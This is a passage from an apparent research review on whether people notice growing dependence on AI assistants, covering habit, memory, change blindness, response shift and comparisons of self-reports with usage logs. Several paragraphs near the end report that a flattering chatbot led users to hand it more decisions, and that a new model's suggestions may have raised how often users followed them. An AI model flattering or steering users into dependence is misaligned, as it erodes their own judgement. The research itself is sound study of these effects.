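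There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Ratings of a passing feeling such as tiredness are likely to be noisy, which would make the feeling look less influential than it is. Psychologists also disagree about what drives habitual behaviour. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* argues that Wood, Mazar and Neal were too quick to dismiss the possibility that goals, rather than direct links between cues and responses, drive it. If goals do, a user who says she opened the assistant to save time may be right about her reason, even if she never stopped to weigh it.

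### Foreseeing that use today raises use tomorrow

A person might know that habits form but fail to notice one forming. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American adults, whose smartphones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The title uses "addiction" in the economic sense of habit formation combined with self-control problems, not as a clinical diagnosis. In their model, using these apps today increases a person's desire to use them later.

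The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The temporary cut weakened the habit, so the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

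Before the bonus began, participants predicted that it would reduce their use by an average of 52 minutes a day. They later predicted, correctly, that part of the reduction would last after the payments stopped. If anything, they expected the effect to last longer than it did.

Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it started. If using the apps now makes them harder to resist later, people who expect to be paid for low use have a reason to start cutting down early. But participants cut their use in those three weeks by only about 5 minutes a day, or 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit formation. Even this reduction may not have been preparation, because most of it came in the first half of the period rather than just before the payments began. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are aware of habit formation but use their phones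 as if they were not paying attention to it.

This complicates the idea that people are simply blind to their habits. An AI user could correctly say in a survey that using an assistant today will make her more likely to use it tomorrow, and still treat each request as if it had no effect on the next. Her answer would show that she understands how habits work, but not that she is keeping track of her own.

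The participants' task was also easier than noticing gradual dependence. They had to predict the effects of a large, sudden cut that the researchers had announced. Use in the control group was fairly steady, so nobody had to detect a slow rise. Even so, people in the control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, after being reminded how much they had recently used the apps. That error is small enough for a rough forecast.

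### Habit in the use of AI assistants

Few researchers have measured whether people's use of AI assistants becomes automatic. Habits need repetition, and many people certainly use AI repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they used AI every day.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is the closest to a direct test. Participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Only six of the 14 were still using it. The chatbot was, if anything, less habit-forming than the games. However, the researchers measured whether people continued, which people can do by choice. A companion chatbot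 assigned by a researcher also differs greatly from an assistant that a person turns to whenever work gets difficult.

Time spent is also a poor measure of automaticity. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with little variation over four weeks. They could have come to start each session with less thought even though their daily use did not grow.

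Interviews provide some evidence that users notice their habits. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 11 people who used AI for emotional support described using it more often or habitually as they came to trust it. One, whom the researchers call Leigh, said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". Leigh had noticed the kind of change that is supposed to go unnoticed when an action becomes automatic. The interviews cannot show how many other users had changed in the same way without noticing, or whether Leigh noticed early or late.

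Milton and colleagues found that young adults associated dependence with habitual use, but by "habitual" the respondents meant frequent use of something they considered necessary. The respondents also described people who turn to a chatbot in every context, appropriate or not. Such a user may have no single cue to notice. Some of these descriptions came from bystanders whom dependent users had told to "ask ChatGPT". A friend or colleague who hears this often enough may recognise the pattern before the user does.

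Longer studies have mostly measured other things. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, notes that the cumulative effects of AI use over longer periods remain unclear. Suh and colleagues conducted a one-year follow-up survey of participants in an earlier experiment, some of whom had agreed to use a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks. The topics they listed included dependence, frequency of use and loneliness, but not automaticity. If the original researchers had asked the four automaticity questions about the same cue every day, those five weeks would have covered the steepest part of a curve like Lally's.

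## Studies of how people remember and judge their own change

Lally's volunteers rated their habits every day, so they didn't have to remember in week twelve how strong a habit had been in week one. Few AI users keep such a record. If a survey asks the office worker whether she relies on the assistant more than she did two years ago, she has to remember how much she relied on it then and judge both periods by the same standard. Psychologists have studied how well people do both, mostly by asking them about their attitudes, skills and health.

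### Working out what one used to be like

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people largely reconstruct their past selves. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe this as a two-step process. A person first assesses how she is now. She then infers how she used to be by applying a belief, which Ross called an implicit theory, about whether that sort of thing stays the same or changes.

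The office worker knows that the assistant now writes most of her emails. She will infer that it also wrote most of them last year if she thinks her way of working hardly changes, or that it wrote fewer if she thinks everyone uses AI more each year. She may feel that she is remembering, but the accuracy of her answer depends on whether her belief about change is right.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman showed in 1973 that people can change their opinions and not remember doing so, as *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts. They asked high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including whether bussing children to school would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students with similar views met in groups to discuss bussing, and in each group a confederate of the researchers argued persuasively for the other side. Many students changed their minds. When asked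 to recall their original answers, they gave answers close to their new opinions, even though they knew that the researchers still had the first questionnaire and would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

Political views show the same pattern over much longer periods. Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, compared the positions Americans had taken nine years earlier with the positions they remembered taking. Their memories resembled their current views more than their original answers. However, some people may have picked a position on the spot in the first survey and had no settled view to recall. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe earlier research by Philip Converse, who found that people's responses to some political questions varied almost randomly over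 time. The office worker did once write her own emails, so she may have more to remember than a person with no firm opinion on a policy.

People also remember changes that never happened. In 1984 Michael Conway and Ross had students rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve the students' grades. Yet those who took it remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, which made it look as if they had improved. Students on the waiting list, who had no reason to think that their skills had changed, did not make this error.

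Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, studied 772 Dutch people who were working from home. In June 2020, they rated their productivity, their stress and three related matters. About five months later, they rated the same things again and also scored how they remembered them being in June. On all five measures, their recollections of June tended to be closer to their new scores than to the scores they had given in June.

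Stroom argues that people's memories of trends are still informative, because the changes they recalled were similar in both surveys. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could have applied the same mistaken belief both times, and Stroom had no scores from March, the earlier of the two months, to check their memories against.

It is hard to predict which belief an AI user will apply. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remembered their political and economic past, notes that Ross thought people apply these theories only under certain conditions but did not explore those conditions. A user's belief that her amount of use has changed is often correct. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so a regular user knows that her use must have risen from nothing. She still has to remember whether most of the rise came in the first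 month or the last year. When the self-described dependent users in Milton and colleagues' study reported a large increase, they may have remembered it or reasoned that a person who depends on a chatbot must once have used it less.

A mistaken belief could do more harm when the question is about skill. Stroom cites research suggesting that people tend to rate their past achievements below their present abilities, and so exaggerate how much they have grown. If the office worker believes that two years of sending polished emails has made her a better writer, she may remember her early emails as clumsier than they were and report an improvement in a skill that has declined.

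### What people miss while they are watching

Memory would matter less if people noticed gradual changes as they happened. The clearest experiments on noticing gradual change are about vision. Psychologists call the failure to see large changes in a scene "change blindness". Before 2000, they had produced it only by interrupting the view, for example with a brief blank screen. They assumed that an uninterrupted change would attract attention.

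Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested this assumption with photographs that changed gradually over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object, such as a chimney, faded into or out of the scene. In another, something changed colour. Viewers knew there would be a change and looked for it, then clicked where they thought it had happened. Other viewers saw the original photograph, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. In a separate control experiment, one photograph replaced the other instantly with no blank screen.

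| Type of change | Instant swap | Swap after a blank screen | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% detected | 57% | 64% |
| Colour changes | 92% detected | 41% | 31% |

Even these low figures may overstate how often people noticed the changes, because people who saw only one photograph from each pair could guess the right place 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. The size of the altered area had no detectable effect on how often people found it. The changes were visible, since a viewer attending to the right part of the picture could watch the chimney fade.

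Gradual changes were clearly much harder to find than instant ones. It is less certain that they were harder to find than changes hidden by an interruption. Gradual colour changes were harder to find, but only by a narrow statistical margin with 12 people in each group, and there was no reliable difference for objects.

Simons and colleagues tentatively suggest that people watching a gradual change did not try to memorise the scene because they expected to notice the change. Partway through a pilot study, one participant switched to a better method, studying the picture at the start, closing their eyes until the end, and then comparing. An AI user could do much the same by writing an email unaided today, putting it away, and comparing it with another written unaided in a year.

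The experiment supports only a modest conclusion about AI use, that a large change in plain view can go unnoticed. Looking at a photograph for twelve seconds mainly tests attention, whereas the office worker sees one email at a time, with days and weekends in between, and can find the trend only by comparing what she remembers. Her change is more like the growth of grass, which Simons and colleagues give as an example of a change too slow to see happening. People do notice that grass has grown, because they remember roughly how short it was or see that it has covered the path. The office worker also has two years in which to notice, and colleagues who may comment, but she doesn't know that there is anything to look for.

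Simons and Rensink (2005) warn against common misconceptions about what researchers can infer from change blindness, such as that a person who misses a change has kept no record of how things were before. She may have that information but never have compared it with the present, as was apparently true of the people in Petitmengin's guided interviews.

### When the standard changes too

A user who remembers last year perfectly can still give a misleading answer if her standard for judging herself has changed. George Howard and colleagues (1979) named this problem "response shift" after evaluating a US Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. According to *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007), participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it, but explained in interviews that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic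 they had been at the start.

Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, points out that even a true experiment, with a control group, can give invalid results if the treatment changes the standard people use to rate themselves. If researchers gave half of a company's employees an AI assistant for a year and then asked everyone how much they relied on AI, the two halves might mean different things by "a lot".

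In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz, who study patients' quality of life, extended the idea to three kinds of change. One of these, recalibration, is a change in the respondent's internal standard of measurement. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. He then has an attack of renal colic, which is far worse than anything he had imagined, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. An AI user's standard could shift similarly after she watches a colleague hand an entire report over to an AI.

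Reprioritisation is a change in how much weight a person gives to each part of what they are judging. After a car crash that leaves someone with a permanent disability, good relationships may matter more to their quality of life than physical abilities do. The office worker might at first judge her reliance mainly by her routine emails and later mainly by the difficult ones. If she still writes the difficult ones herself, she could rate her reliance lower even as the assistant takes over everything else.

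Reconceptualisation is a change in what a concept means to a person. Someone who has been through depression may come to see exhaustion as part of mental health, when they used to see it as physical. Similarly, a user might at first count asking for a synonym as "relying on AI", but two years later apply the phrase only to emails they send without reading.

Researchers disagree about whether these are forms of response shift or causes of it. Vanier and colleagues treat them as causes, and say that response shift occurs whenever the change in people's answers is not fully explained by the change in what the questions are meant to measure. Leaving aside random error, this gives a simple equation:

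reported change = true change + shift in standard

Suppose a survey asks the office worker two years in a row to rate her agreement with "I rely on AI a lot" from 1 to 7. In the first year the assistant drafts 20% of her emails and she answers 3. In the second year it drafts 70%, but "a lot" has come to mean more to her, so she answers 3 again. Suppose also that in the first year she would have rated 70% a 6, and that she would now rate 20% a 1.

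| | Emails the assistant drafts | Rating by her first-year standard | Rating by her second-year standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | **3** | 1 |
| Second year | 70% | 6 | **3** |

The survey records only the two ratings in bold. By her first-year standard, the true change is 6 − 3 = 3 points. She now gives 70% a 3, but would have given it a 6 before, so the shift in standard is 3 − 6 = −3 points. The reported change is therefore 3 + (−3) = 0.

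The shift can also raise her answer when her behaviour hasn't changed. If she reads several articles about people becoming dependent on AI, she may decide that having an assistant draft a fifth of her emails is a lot after all. Her answer then goes from 3 to 5, and the equation becomes 2 = 0 + 2. A researcher who has only her answers can't distinguish this from a real increase, because the equation has two unknowns. Statistical tests can sometimes detect a changed standard, but they require many people to answer several questions.

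### Asking people to re-rate the past

As a simpler remedy, Howard and colleagues asked people at the end of a study to rate themselves twice, once as they were now and once as they had been at the beginning. Health researchers call the second rating a then-test. Because people give both ratings within minutes of each other, they presumably use the same standard, so the difference should be free of response shift. In the example, the office worker would rate this year at 3 and last year at 1, revealing the increase.

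The size of the increase would still be uncertain, because it is 3 points by her old standard and 2 by her new one, and neither is the correct number. Nimon and Allen cite a similar warning that, once standards have shifted, the size of the gap between an original rating and a re-rating is as hard to interpret as an ordinary before-and-after difference.

There is good evidence that re-rating can help. Howard and colleagues repeated the Air Force study with two groups. The group that rated itself before and after the workshop reported no change in dogmatism, but 71% of those who gave both ratings afterwards said they had become less dogmatic. This might only show that people like to report progress, but another of their studies compared self-ratings with judges' ratings. Students on a semester-long course in helping skills interviewed volunteer clients before and after the course, and judges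 rated the interviews. The judges saw a significant improvement. The students' final ratings of themselves were also significantly higher than their re-ratings of their earlier skills, but not significantly higher than their original ratings.

The researchers then asked these students to recall their original ratings, and on average their memories were almost exactly right. Many volunteered explanations of why they now thought those ratings were wrong. In Conway and Ross's study, by contrast, students remembered their original ratings as lower than they were. It may matter that the helping course had actually worked, so the students did not need to revise the past to see progress.

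A course in helping skills also teaches people what good helping looks like, so their later judgment is better informed. AI users get no such training. A semester is also short compared with the two years the office worker would have to recall.

Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, studied what people think about when they re-rate the past. Before radiotherapy, they asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions about their health and quality of life. At the end of treatment, typically about six weeks later, the patients answered the same questions for the present and then for the week before the first interview. The interviewers reminded them of that interview and gave them time to think back.

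The method works as intended only if each patient uses the same standard of comparison for the last two sets of answers, which the patients gave in one sitting. Their standards differed between those two sets in 83 cases, and between the original answers and the answers at the end of treatment in 70 cases. One woman rated her current quality of life at 3, comparing it with her life before cancer, and her earlier quality of life at 7, comparing it with how she felt now.

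Patients also had trouble returning to the right week. Only 60 of 162 re-ratings referred to the same period as the original answer and described the patient's state in the same way. A man with oesophageal cancer said that his illness had not interfered with his social life at all, because he was thinking of the time before his diagnosis. The sample is small, and thinking aloud may have changed how people answered. But these patients were recalling one of the most memorable periods of their lives after six weeks, with help. An AI user recalling an ordinary month of emails from two years ago would probably find it harder.

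Under Ross's theory, the office worker could misremember how much she relied on the assistant last year. Asked to re-rate that year, she starts from her belief that she has always worked in much the same way, assumes that the assistant drafted about 70% of her emails then too, and gives the year a 3. She again reports no change, this time because of her memory. If she believed instead that everyone's reliance is growing, she might give last year a 1 even if the assistant had been drafting 70% all along.

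Re-rating therefore removes one error but may add another, and it is hard to tell how much of each is present. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* reports figures for both recall bias and response shift. The two agreed well (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they were not measuring separate things. Patients with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress also remembered their earlier health as worse than they had rated it at the time. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee-surgery patients, acknowledges that no valid method exists for separating recall error from a changed standard. The study ignored differences of less than 10 points on a 100-point scale, which excludes small memory errors but not large ones.

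These problems are a reason to keep the original rating as well. *Retrospective Pretest* points out that Howard and colleagues recommended adding the re-rating to the usual before-and-after questions, though later evaluators have promoted it as a replacement. When the office worker re-rates last year's 3 as a 1, a researcher can tell that either her standard or her memory has changed only by comparing the 1 with the original 3.

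Better survey wording can prevent some of these errors. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that response shift was smaller when the points on the scale had explicit descriptions. "The assistant drafted more than half of the emails I sent last week" leaves less room for respondents' standards to shift than "I rely on AI a lot", and if the survey includes it every year, respondents don't have to remember the year before. The office worker would still have to count her emails and decide whether the assistant drafted one if she supplied the notes and it wrote the sentences. She could check her count against her chat history and might find that it was wrong.

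## Comparisons of what people say about their use with logs of it

Researchers were comparing people's reports of their own behaviour with machine logs well before AI assistants existed, mostly for phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 such studies. Across 66 comparisons, covering about 52,000 people in total, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38.

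### What a correlation of 0.38 means for one person's answer

A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers rose exactly in step with their logged use, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. At a correlation of 0.38, if two people report how much they use their phones, the one who reports more use actually uses the phone more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that answers and logs both follow a bell curve.

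A person's answer is also a poor guide to how much they use their phone. Suppose a group's logged use averages 180 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 60 minutes. A researcher who knows nothing else about a member should guess 180 minutes, and the typical error will be 60 minutes. If the member's answer is one standard deviation above the average answer, the correlation of 0.38 between answers and logs raises the best guess to 180 + 0.38 × 60, or about 203 minutes. The typical error falls only to about 56 minutes.

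Self-reports can correlate perfectly with logs and still all be wrong, as they would be if everyone reported exactly twice their real use. Parry and colleagues therefore also compared averages, and the average report was within 5% of the average logged use in only three of 49 comparisons. The average report was too high in 23 comparisons and too low in another 23, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

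Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about things such as excessive use, had an even weaker correlation with logs, at 0.25. The answers could still be right, since people can have a troubled relationship with a device they use moderately, and Parry and colleagues think these questionnaires measure something different from the amount of use. But researchers cannot treat a high score as a sign of heavy use.

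Logs contain errors too. Some phone trackers count an app running in the background as active use, so tracking errors may explain part of the disagreement. Parry and colleagues still expect logs to be more accurate than memory, especially for activities that people do often and in between other things, which are particularly hard to recall. Many people now use AI assistants this way.

### Random error and error that grows with use

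Some kinds of error distort measurements of change more than others. Suppose the office worker goes from 10 requests a day to 40 and reports her use at both times.

| | At the start | Two years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual requests per day | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Her answers with random error | 13 | 37 | 24 |
| Her answers if she always misses five | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Her answers if she misses more as her use grows | 9 | 20 | 11 |

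Random error makes her own answers unreliable, but in a large survey people's errors would largely cancel out, and the average increase would be close to 30. A constant undercount doesn't affect the measured change, because it lowers both answers by the same amount. But an undercount that grows with use hides most of her increase, and a larger survey won't help if other people make the same mistake.

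Parry and colleagues could not determine which kind of error is more common, although several of the studies they reviewed found that accuracy depended on how much people used the medium. Ernala, Burke and colleagues examined this in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (2020), using Facebook's server logs, which two of them could access as employees. They surveyed 49,934 users in 15 countries. Each person answered one of ten questions about their use, and the correlations between the answers and the logs ranged from 0.23 to 0.42. Three of the questions show how much the errors depend on what a survey asks.

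| Question | Correlation with logs | Answered too low | Answered too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many hours a day do you use Facebook? (any number) | 0.29 | 11% | 89% |
| How many times a day do you visit? (five choices) | 0.42 | 49% | 18% |
| How much do you use it compared with most people? (five choices) | 0.23 | 68% | 11% |

People who estimated their hours said four on average, but the true figure was 1.3. People asked about visits tended to report too few. Requests to an assistant are more like visits, since many take only a few seconds, so surveys could overestimate AI use if they ask for hours and underestimate it if they ask for the number of requests.

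The survey's respondents were particularly bad at comparing their use with that of "most people". They had spent more than twice as much time on Facebook in the previous month as a random sample of users, yet two-thirds of those who compared themselves with others placed themselves too low. Heavy users of an AI assistant may make the same mistake, especially if their friends and colleagues are also heavy users.

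On the questions that let people enter any number, heavier Facebook users made larger errors. The correlations were weak (0.10 to 0.23) and do not show whether heavier users reported too much or too little. They might only mean that large numbers are harder to estimate, so they do not establish the growing undercount in the last row of the office worker's table.

Two multiple-choice questions, one about time and one about visits, largely avoided the problem, since people who spent more time on the site made no larger errors on them. But the top answer for visits was "More than 15 times per day", which was already true of 42% of respondents. Someone whose visits had risen from 16 a day to 60 would have ticked the same box both times. A yearly survey of AI use would need answer options high enough to record such increases.

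Asking people how sure they are would not help identify the accurate answers. Respondents typically rated their answers between "somewhat" and "very" accurate, but these ratings were almost unrelated to their actual errors (−0.07). Ernala and colleagues suggest that people who find a question easy may put little effort into answering it.

### How much people use ChatGPT and how they use it

Quinten Voncken (2025) made a similar comparison for ChatGPT in his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*. He surveyed 93 people and invited them to donate their chat histories, a method called data donation. He then compared the answers of 24 respondents with 24 donated logs.

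The survey and the logs roughly matched on the amount of use but not on what the sessions were like. Minutes per session and sessions per day were similar, and respondents reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs contained. But paragraph-length requests were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey, while one-line requests were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, including coding and translation, compared with two in the survey.

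Voncken concludes that self-reports give a workable indication of how much people use ChatGPT but miss short, repetitive and technical exchanges. That would fit Wood and colleagues' finding that people think less about what they are doing when it is a habit. For example, a user may remember writing a careful paragraph about a difficult client but forget typing "shorter" twenty times.

To protect privacy, however, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own log. Similar averages can hide large individual errors, because one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. With only 24 people in each group, some of the differences might also reflect who happened to be in each one. His result therefore doesn't contradict the poor individual accuracy in the Facebook study. It supports using surveys to estimate a group's average more than trusting any one user's answer.

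Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, used an automated interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work with AI. Of these, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning that it worked with them on a task, and 35% described it as automation, meaning that it did the task itself. The company's most recent analysis of Claude conversations found less augmentation than the interviews did, with 47% of tasks classed as augmentation and 49% as automation.

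Anthropic lists several possible explanations for the difference besides people overstating how much they collaborate. The main one is that the interviewees and the users in the logs were different people. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms and may have used several AI products for different purposes. Someone who discusses ideas with ChatGPT and has Claude write the final report would accurately describe a mix of collaboration and delegation, but the Claude logs would contain only the report. People may also rework a text after the conversation ends, which makes their use more collaborative than it appears in the log.

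The two percentages are also shares of different things, people in the interviews and tasks in the logs. Suppose 65 of 100 people use AI mainly for augmentation, which makes up 60% of their tasks and 25% of the other 35 people's tasks. If they all do the same number of tasks, augmentation accounts for 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 25%, or about 48% of the total. The gap between 65% and 48% is almost exactly the one Anthropic found, even though everyone in this example reported their use accurately.

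The interviews with the 125 creative professionals are better evidence on self-report. All of them wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged moments when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A musician began a similar admission with "I hate to admit it". These people could report their reliance when an interviewer asked about particular pieces of work, though nobody checked their estimates. Others may have kept quiet, given the musician's reluctance and the stigma around using AI at work that 69% of the general group of professionals mentioned.

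### Hiding, forgetting and not counting it

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of this under-reporting comes from concealment. They studied paid research participants on Prolific, where using a chatbot to answer questions can break a study's rules. Of 504 people asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study.

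Another 1,996 people answered in a way that hid their individual responses. They read lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. For each list, some people saw an extra statement saying that they had used AI to help complete a study. The difference between their average count and that of the people who didn't see it gives an estimate of the share who counted the statement as true. That estimate was 14%, which was not significantly higher than the 11% from the direct question.

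The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to their records of completed studies, and found that 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one. These workers were not the people surveyed, and all of them used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But about 63% of the survey respondents were weekly users too. If 68% of those had used ChatGPT on a study, the figure for the whole survey would be at least 43%, even if no one else had. Frequency of use therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although people who donate their histories may differ in other ways.

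If secrecy were the main reason, the hidden method should have produced a much higher figure than the direct question, unless people did not trust it. Forgetting is a plausible alternative explanation. AI assistance appeared in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions from donors, who averaged about 1,700 each, so many would have had to remember a few occasions over several years. They also may not have thought of what they did as using AI "to help complete" a study, since 40% of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. The 68% may be somewhat too high, because software identified the assisted submissions, and one mistake among a worker's 1,700 or so submissions would be enough to misclassify that worker.

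Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in the rate of AI assistance with this task over more than three years, so a worker who assumed that everyone uses AI more each year would have been wrong in this case.

### Asking AI to decide or asking it to help one think

Cheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people's accounts with their own chat histories. Their distinction between Editors and Ghost-writers describes the change in the office worker's emails. Their full typology covers eight roles that an assistant can play when people ask about personal or subjective matters. In four "oracle" roles, the user asks the assistant to settle the matter, while in the other four the user asks for help settling it.

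| What the user is trying to do | Asks the assistant to settle it | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand someone | Interpreter: says whether a text means she is upset | Contextualizer: gives several ways to read the text |
| Judge something | Evaluator: says whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: explains what might make it fair or unfair |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: picks the user's fitness goals | Strategist: suggests ways to choose them |
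| Write something | Ghost-writer: decides what to say and writes it | Editor: improves the user's draft |

The researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions and had at least 50 past conversations. Before seeing any data, participants chose which of the eight roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. They then downloaded their chat histories and uploaded them to a tool in which a language model assigned each message to a role or none. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

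#### The rise over time

Among the donors' personal and subjective questions, the share that asked the AI to settle the matter rose over time, with a correlation of 0.80 across successive three-month periods. Requests for the AI to decide what to do and to interpret people or situations rose, while requests for possible strategies fell.

This increase is uncertain, partly because the earliest period contained only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 messages from all 52 in the latest. The people who began later may always have asked AI to decide things for them, which would raise the average without anyone changing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate changes in behaviour from changes in the models and in who was using them. When they counted all messages, including factual questions and coding, the share went from 7.3% to 13.0%, but the trend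 was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Other records show a similar trend. In the public WildChat conversations, requests to interpret and to evaluate became a larger share of personal questions, though only the rise in requests to interpret held up across all messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied about 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 users. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to do next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Much of that increase came after the release of a new model, GPT-4o, so the assistant's tendency to make suggestions may explain it as much as any change in the users.

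Cheng and colleagues have experimental evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects how often people ask it to settle matters for them. They analysed messages from 1,015 people whom other researchers had randomly assigned to talk for three weeks to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. People asked the flattering and challenging chatbots to settle matters in about 5.5% of messages, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. With the flattering chatbot, the share also grew over the three weeks.

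The donated data don't show the office worker's shift from editing to ghost-writing. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a work-related message was a request for ghost-writing fell by about 20% a year, and the odds that it was a request for editing fell by about 15% a year. If many donors had been moving from editing to ghost-writing, ghost-writing requests should have declined more slowly than editing requests. Work-related requests for the AI to make decisions and judgments did become more common. Someone who watched for dependence only in her writing might therefore have missed it in her decisions and judgments.

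#### The gap between reports and logs

Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they used most. Random guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so the donors knew a little about their use.

They were also more likely to underreport the oracle roles than the helping roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent in the logs, the person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the helping roles. Across the group, asking the AI to decide what to do was the most common role in the logs but came fourth in the self-reports. Asking it to lay out considerations, the Deliberator role, was second-to-last in the logs but came second in the self-reports.

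Random forgetting would not produce such a lopsided pattern. People may prefer to think they make up their own minds. The researchers tried to limit the effect of this preference by mentioning only benefits of AI use and avoiding the word "oracle", but "Decide what I should do" is still a less flattering description than "Help me think through possible options or next steps".

Part of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. The survey described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", which could easily include looking up facts about a medical treatment or a used car. The model that labelled the messages would not have assigned purely factual questions to any role. Donors who had such questions in mind would have ranked this role too high by the researchers' definition, even though they described their behaviour correctly.

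Logs also show only what people typed. A user might write "should I take the job?" because it is quicker than asking for a list of considerations, then treat the answer as one opinion among several. She would report that AI helps her think, although the log would show her asking it to decide. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture what people do with the answers.

The labels may also be inaccurate. The researchers compared the model's labels with those of two human experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were 0.65 and 0.71. The experts agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the model, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply. The model and the experts agreed on just over 70% of the test messages. With that many errors, the role that appears most often in someone's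 labeled logs could be the wrong one, especially if two roles were nearly tied. Some of the 40 donors counted as wrong may therefore have reported their use correctly.

The periods may not match either. The survey asked about the past six months, but the histories went back years, and the paper does not mention limiting the comparison to recent messages. This is less of a problem because the donors sent far more messages in the later periods.

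The donors were also an unusual group. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. People willing to share their chats may differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that, among users of companion chatbots, those who donated their chats had used the chatbot for longer and disclosed more to it.

The most important limit of this evidence on gradual dependence is that donors ranked the roles for a single period, and nobody asked them how their use had changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people fail to notice because their use changes slowly. That is reasonable, but people could make the same ranking errors if their use had been constant for years. A donor might also misjudge the ranking and still know that she asks AI to make more decisions than she used to.

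#### What donors said when they saw their histories

The tool then showed the donors charts of how they used AI and how this had changed, with examples from their own messages. In their written reactions, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" That donor was roughly right about the amount of use but wrong about the kind, the same pattern Voncken found.

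All but one of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate. This alone is weak support for the labels, since most people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted photographs they had rejected moments before. The donors, however, had their own messages in front of them. Their surprise is also hard to interpret, because the charts covered topics, roles and trends, any of which could have surprised them.

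Some donors readily offered explanations. One said they doubted themselves a lot and worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. Another had noticed that they asked AI to make decisions during stressful periods and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. These two explanations may be accurate, or they may be plausible theories that the donors formed when they saw the charts, as Nisbett and Wilson would suspect. A third donor described just typing "what comes to my head", which sounds more like a habit.

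Of the donors, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four said they used it less than they would like. When they described one change they would make, 19 wanted to rely less on AI to settle things for them, seven wanted to use AI more, and six wanted no change. The study did not track whether they kept to these intentions.

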